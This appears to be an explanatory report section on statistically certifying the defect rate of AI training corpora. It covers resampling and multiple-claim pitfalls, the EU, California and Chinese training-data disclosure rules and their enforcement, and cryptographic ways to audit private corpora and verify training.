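### How a valid test can still mislead

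A developer whose corpus fails can draw another sample. In China's check of 4,000 items, a corpus with 4.5 percent defects passes about 7 percent of the time. With ten fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about one half. The developer could then publish a certificate that reports only the passing sample, and every line of it would be true. Yet the ten samples together would leave little doubt that the corpus is over the 4 percent limit. They would contain about 1,800 defects in 40,000 documents, while a corpus with exactly 4 percent defects would produce 1,600, give or take 80.

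This is why the Lantern certificate includes the sentence about other samples. An author who drew several samples from the same version should list them all and pool the counts. Drawing a new sample after a real repair is legitimate, but a developer who resamples after each of ten trivial changes has the same even chance of a pass as one who resamples ten times without changing anything. If both sides want to allow ten attempts, they can divide the risk among the attempts in advance. To keep the total risk of passing a corpus with 4 percent defects below 5 percent, each sample of 4,000 could contain at most 128 defects, compared with 139 for a single attempt.

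Testing many claims at once causes a similar problem to comparing many groups. Readers can mark the same documents for spam, wrong language, hate speech and so on, and each category can have its own upper bound. The more bounds a certificate contains, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong.

The remedy is again the Bonferroni correction, which divides one error allowance among all the claims. With 20 claims, the correction only about doubles the sample needed to rule out a 1 percent defect rate, from 299 clean documents at 95 percent confidence to 597 at 99.75 percent. The same 597 documents can support all 20 claims. The shares don't have to be equal, so an author could assign 4 of the 5 percentage points to illegal content and split the remaining point among the other 19 claims. An author who tests 20 languages and prints the five best results still has to divide the allowance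 by 20. A buyer who cares about a single claim, and chose it before seeing the results, can use the uncorrected bound.

The Lantern certificate contains two claims, each at 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. Splitting a 5 percent error allowance equally between them would raise the joint confidence to at least 95 percent and increase the defect bound only from 3.2 to 3.3 percent.

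Certificates also go out of date, least obviously when a developer remixes the corpus by changing the proportions of its sources. Suppose one source supplies 5 percent of a corpus and 20 percent of that source's documents are defective, compared with 1.5 percent of documents elsewhere. The overall defect rate is 2.4 percent. If the developer then includes that source five times, as developers do with text they consider valuable, the rate rises to 5.4 percent without any new pages.

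A certificate still limits the defect rate after filtering, but more loosely, because deleting documents can't create new defects but does shrink the total. If a new filter cuts Lantern from ten billion documents to eight billion, at most 318 million of those left are defective, or 4.0 percent. The filter probably removed many of the defective documents, but the developer needs a new sample to claim a lower rate. The certificate doesn't apply to a recrawl, because the pages are different and their quality may have changed. The spam share that Zhang and colleagues measured in Common Crawl's Chinese pages doubled in a year.

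### What disclosure rules ask for

Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10 percent, or fewer for small companies) and describe how they removed illegal content. For the amount of text, they tick one of three boxes: under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more. The middle box covers both a corpus of two billion tokens and the Olmo 3 mix, which is about 3,000 times as large.

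The Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. It doesn't ask for a defect rate, a sample size or a margin of error either. It hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, but a list of sources without proportions is of limited use for that.

California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, has twelve disclosure items for developers. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces them as amended by a later bill. The items include whether the datasets contain personal information and whether the developer cleaned the data, and why. For the number of data points, a general range is enough. A developer who removed 1% of the defects and one who removed nearly all of them can both truthfully answer that they cleaned the data.

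Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to suspend the law for xAI, and that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Even if that is true of a list of sources, it is much less true of a measured rate, because a rival who reads that at most 3.2 percent of Lantern is spam learns almost nothing about where the rest came from.

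China's GB/T 45654-2025 comes closest to requiring a measurement. Assessors who follow its reference methods check 4,000 items and require at least 96 percent to be clean. But the test sets no confidence level, so a developer who reports "96.1 percent" has met it. Under the standard, developers also may not use purchased training data unless the seller provides commitments on its source, quality and safety, with supporting material. A certificate like Lantern's would be a good way to make such a commitment, although the clause doesn't specify how to measure quality.

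The main change in 2026 has been enforcement. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to fine providers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Large developers were slow to publish their summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five against 242 criteria. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based on this method, had found 80 summaries by early December, when 46 models still lacked one.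 The tracker gave Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+.

These grades measure only the quality of the summary, because the evaluators don't see the data. A developer who gave a clear and complete account of a corpus full of spam could earn an A+. Many summaries don't identify the corpus. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers mention Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none had listed the websites they crawl themselves. Without the version, nobody can look up the pages or draw a sample from them.

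### Who can draw a sample from a private corpus

Anyone can sample an open corpus such as the Olmo 3 mix, but only the developer and those authorized by the developer or by law can sample a private one.

The AI Office has the strongest legal position in Europe. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It is unclear whether "information" under Article 91 would include 4,000 documents drawn at random. The Commission plans to check whether providers filled in the form for the public summaries correctly, but not whether particular content is in the data.

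In China, assessors who follow the reference methods sample the training data directly, but for individual sources such as websites, they review at least a tenth of the developer's own inspection records. Reviewing records can show that a developer followed its procedure, but the assessor inherits every mistake the developer's inspectors made.

A supplier can submit to a fair sample without handing over the whole corpus. If the supplier publishes the root of a Merkle tree before the draw, it has to disclose only the 4,000 selected documents and the neighbouring hashes that prove they belong to the corpus. For a corpus of ten billion documents, those hashes take up about 4 megabytes. If the documents average 5,000 bytes, the corpus is 50 terabytes, and one processor core hashing a gigabyte per second can process it in about 14 hours. The auditor sees only 0.00004 percent of the corpus, but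 reading those documents takes far more work than the cryptography.

Some suppliers can't disclose even 4,000 documents, for instance because the documents contain medical records. These suppliers could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a file that lets a checker verify the result of a computation without seeing its inputs. The supplier would prove that a published classifier flagged 88 of the selected documents. Such proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's system zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 4,000 runs in sequence would take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Several machines can share the work, and newer systems are probably faster.

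Besides being slow, a zero-knowledge proof shows what the classifier flagged but not whether it was right, and people who can't see the documents can't measure its mistakes on them. Running the classifier inside a sealed part of a processor that signs the result takes less computation, but it has the same limit and also requires the user to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Proving that a model was trained on the certified corpus is harder still. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that developers save copies of a model throughout training, along with a record of the training data and the order in which it was used. A checker could then repeat selected parts of the training run and compare the results. Repeating 1 percent of a run takes about 1 percent of its computation, which is still a large amount for the biggest models. The checker also needs access to the data and the model's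 weights, and has to allow for small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

A zero-knowledge proof of the training itself would remove the need for access, but it takes far more computation. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, took 15 minutes to prove a single training step, on 16 images, for an image classifier with ten million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps. Until such proofs take much less computation, buyers who can't inspect the training records have to trust the developer's claim that the certified corpus is the one the model learned from.
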